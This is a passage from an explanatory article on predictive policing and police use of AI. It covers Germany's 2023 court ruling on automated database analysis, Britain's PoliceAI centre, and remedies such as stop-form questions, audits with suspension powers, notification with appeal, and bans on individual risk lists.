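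In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on state laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link and search their databases automatically. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. The court accepted that police may analyze data this way in principle, but found that the laws set too low a threshold for it. The more an analysis can reveal about people, and the more bystanders' data it takes in, the more serious and specific the danger must be before police may run it. The court added that self-learning systems need special safeguards because people can't easily follow how these systems reach their results. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

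The people who brought the German case could challenge the law itself without having to prove that police had analysed their data, which they could hardly have known. In the United States, Schott could sue only after deputies had searched his car.

### Britain's national centre

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's ban and is expanding its use of prediction. In January 2026 the government announced PoliceAI, a national centre that will test AI tools and help the 43 police forces of England and Wales adopt them. The plan included more than £115 million for police AI and automation over three years. The knife crime map that forces received in 2026 is an early part of this expansion. The government also wants a real-time crime map of England and Wales by 2030, and has proposed building it from police, council and social services data.

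A national centre could make accountability easier. It can afford statisticians that a small force can't, and one published test could replace 43 private ones. But it also lets local commanders and the centre blame each other, since the centre approves the map and the commanders decide where to send officers. A mistake in a national map would also affect every force at once, as a bad rule in driving software affects a whole fleet. The government has promised a public register of the AI that forces use, which will be more useful if it names someone who has to answer for each system.

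### Choosing remedies

Police have a good argument for using models of this kind, because a documented model is easier to examine than an officer's hunch. In the Los Angeles review, for example, inspectors could count 112 people with no points because they had a database, but nobody could have counted the people officers were watching on instinct. A former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the agency's plate-reading system was a more sophisticated version of agents' old hunches about smugglers' routes. Those hunches left even less for a court to examine.

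But police can claim that their forecasts are easy to check only if they keep the records and let someone else read them. The Los Angeles inspectors chose 101 listed people for closer study and received no bulletin for 42 of them. A wall stop is worse than a missing record because it leaves a false one.

A public register would show residents that their police force uses a forecast, but not whether the forecast led to a particular stop. The easiest way to find out is to add a question to the form officers fill in after a stop, asking whether a forecast, list or tip contributed to it. If officers found something illegal in 5% of the stops that followed a forecast and 15% of the others, the commander would have to explain why she still uses the forecast to choose whom to stop. Officers could answer the question dishonestly, but a supervisor could compare their answers with the lists and messages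 the officers had received.

Independent audits can find problems that no individual could, but in both American cities they came too late. Los Angeles had used LASER for more than seven years before the inspector general reported on it. California's DMV took Waymo's cars off freeways within a week of the incidents in November 2026. An auditor of police software would be more effective if it had a similar power to suspend a program, especially when the force can't produce the records needed to judge it.

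Notifying the people affected is harder, because police can't warn a suspect in the middle of an investigation, but they could tell him afterwards. American federal law requires notice to people named in a wiretap order, normally within 90 days of the tap's end. Notice should come with a right of appeal, as the Los Angeles inspector general recommended. Otherwise a letter telling someone that he is on a police list is little more than a threat. An appeal would let him point out, for example, that a court acquitted him. For crime maps, a force could publish last month's map, so that residents could see how often it had sent patrols to their street but burglars couldn't see where officers will be tonight.

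The case for a ban is strongest for lists that direct police enforcement at individuals. Chicago's pilot had no detectable protective effect, and Pasco's list led to years of harassment. There is less reason to ban maps, which can guide foot patrols of the kind that worked in Pittsburgh. Lawmakers would have to word a ban carefully, because one that covers only AI systems, as the EU's does, might not apply to simpler scoring methods. LASER's points were simple enough to add up by hand, and a lawyer for the Pasco residents called the sheriff's algorithm "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". A law that forbade police to stop or visit people because of a risk score would apply however they had calculated the score.
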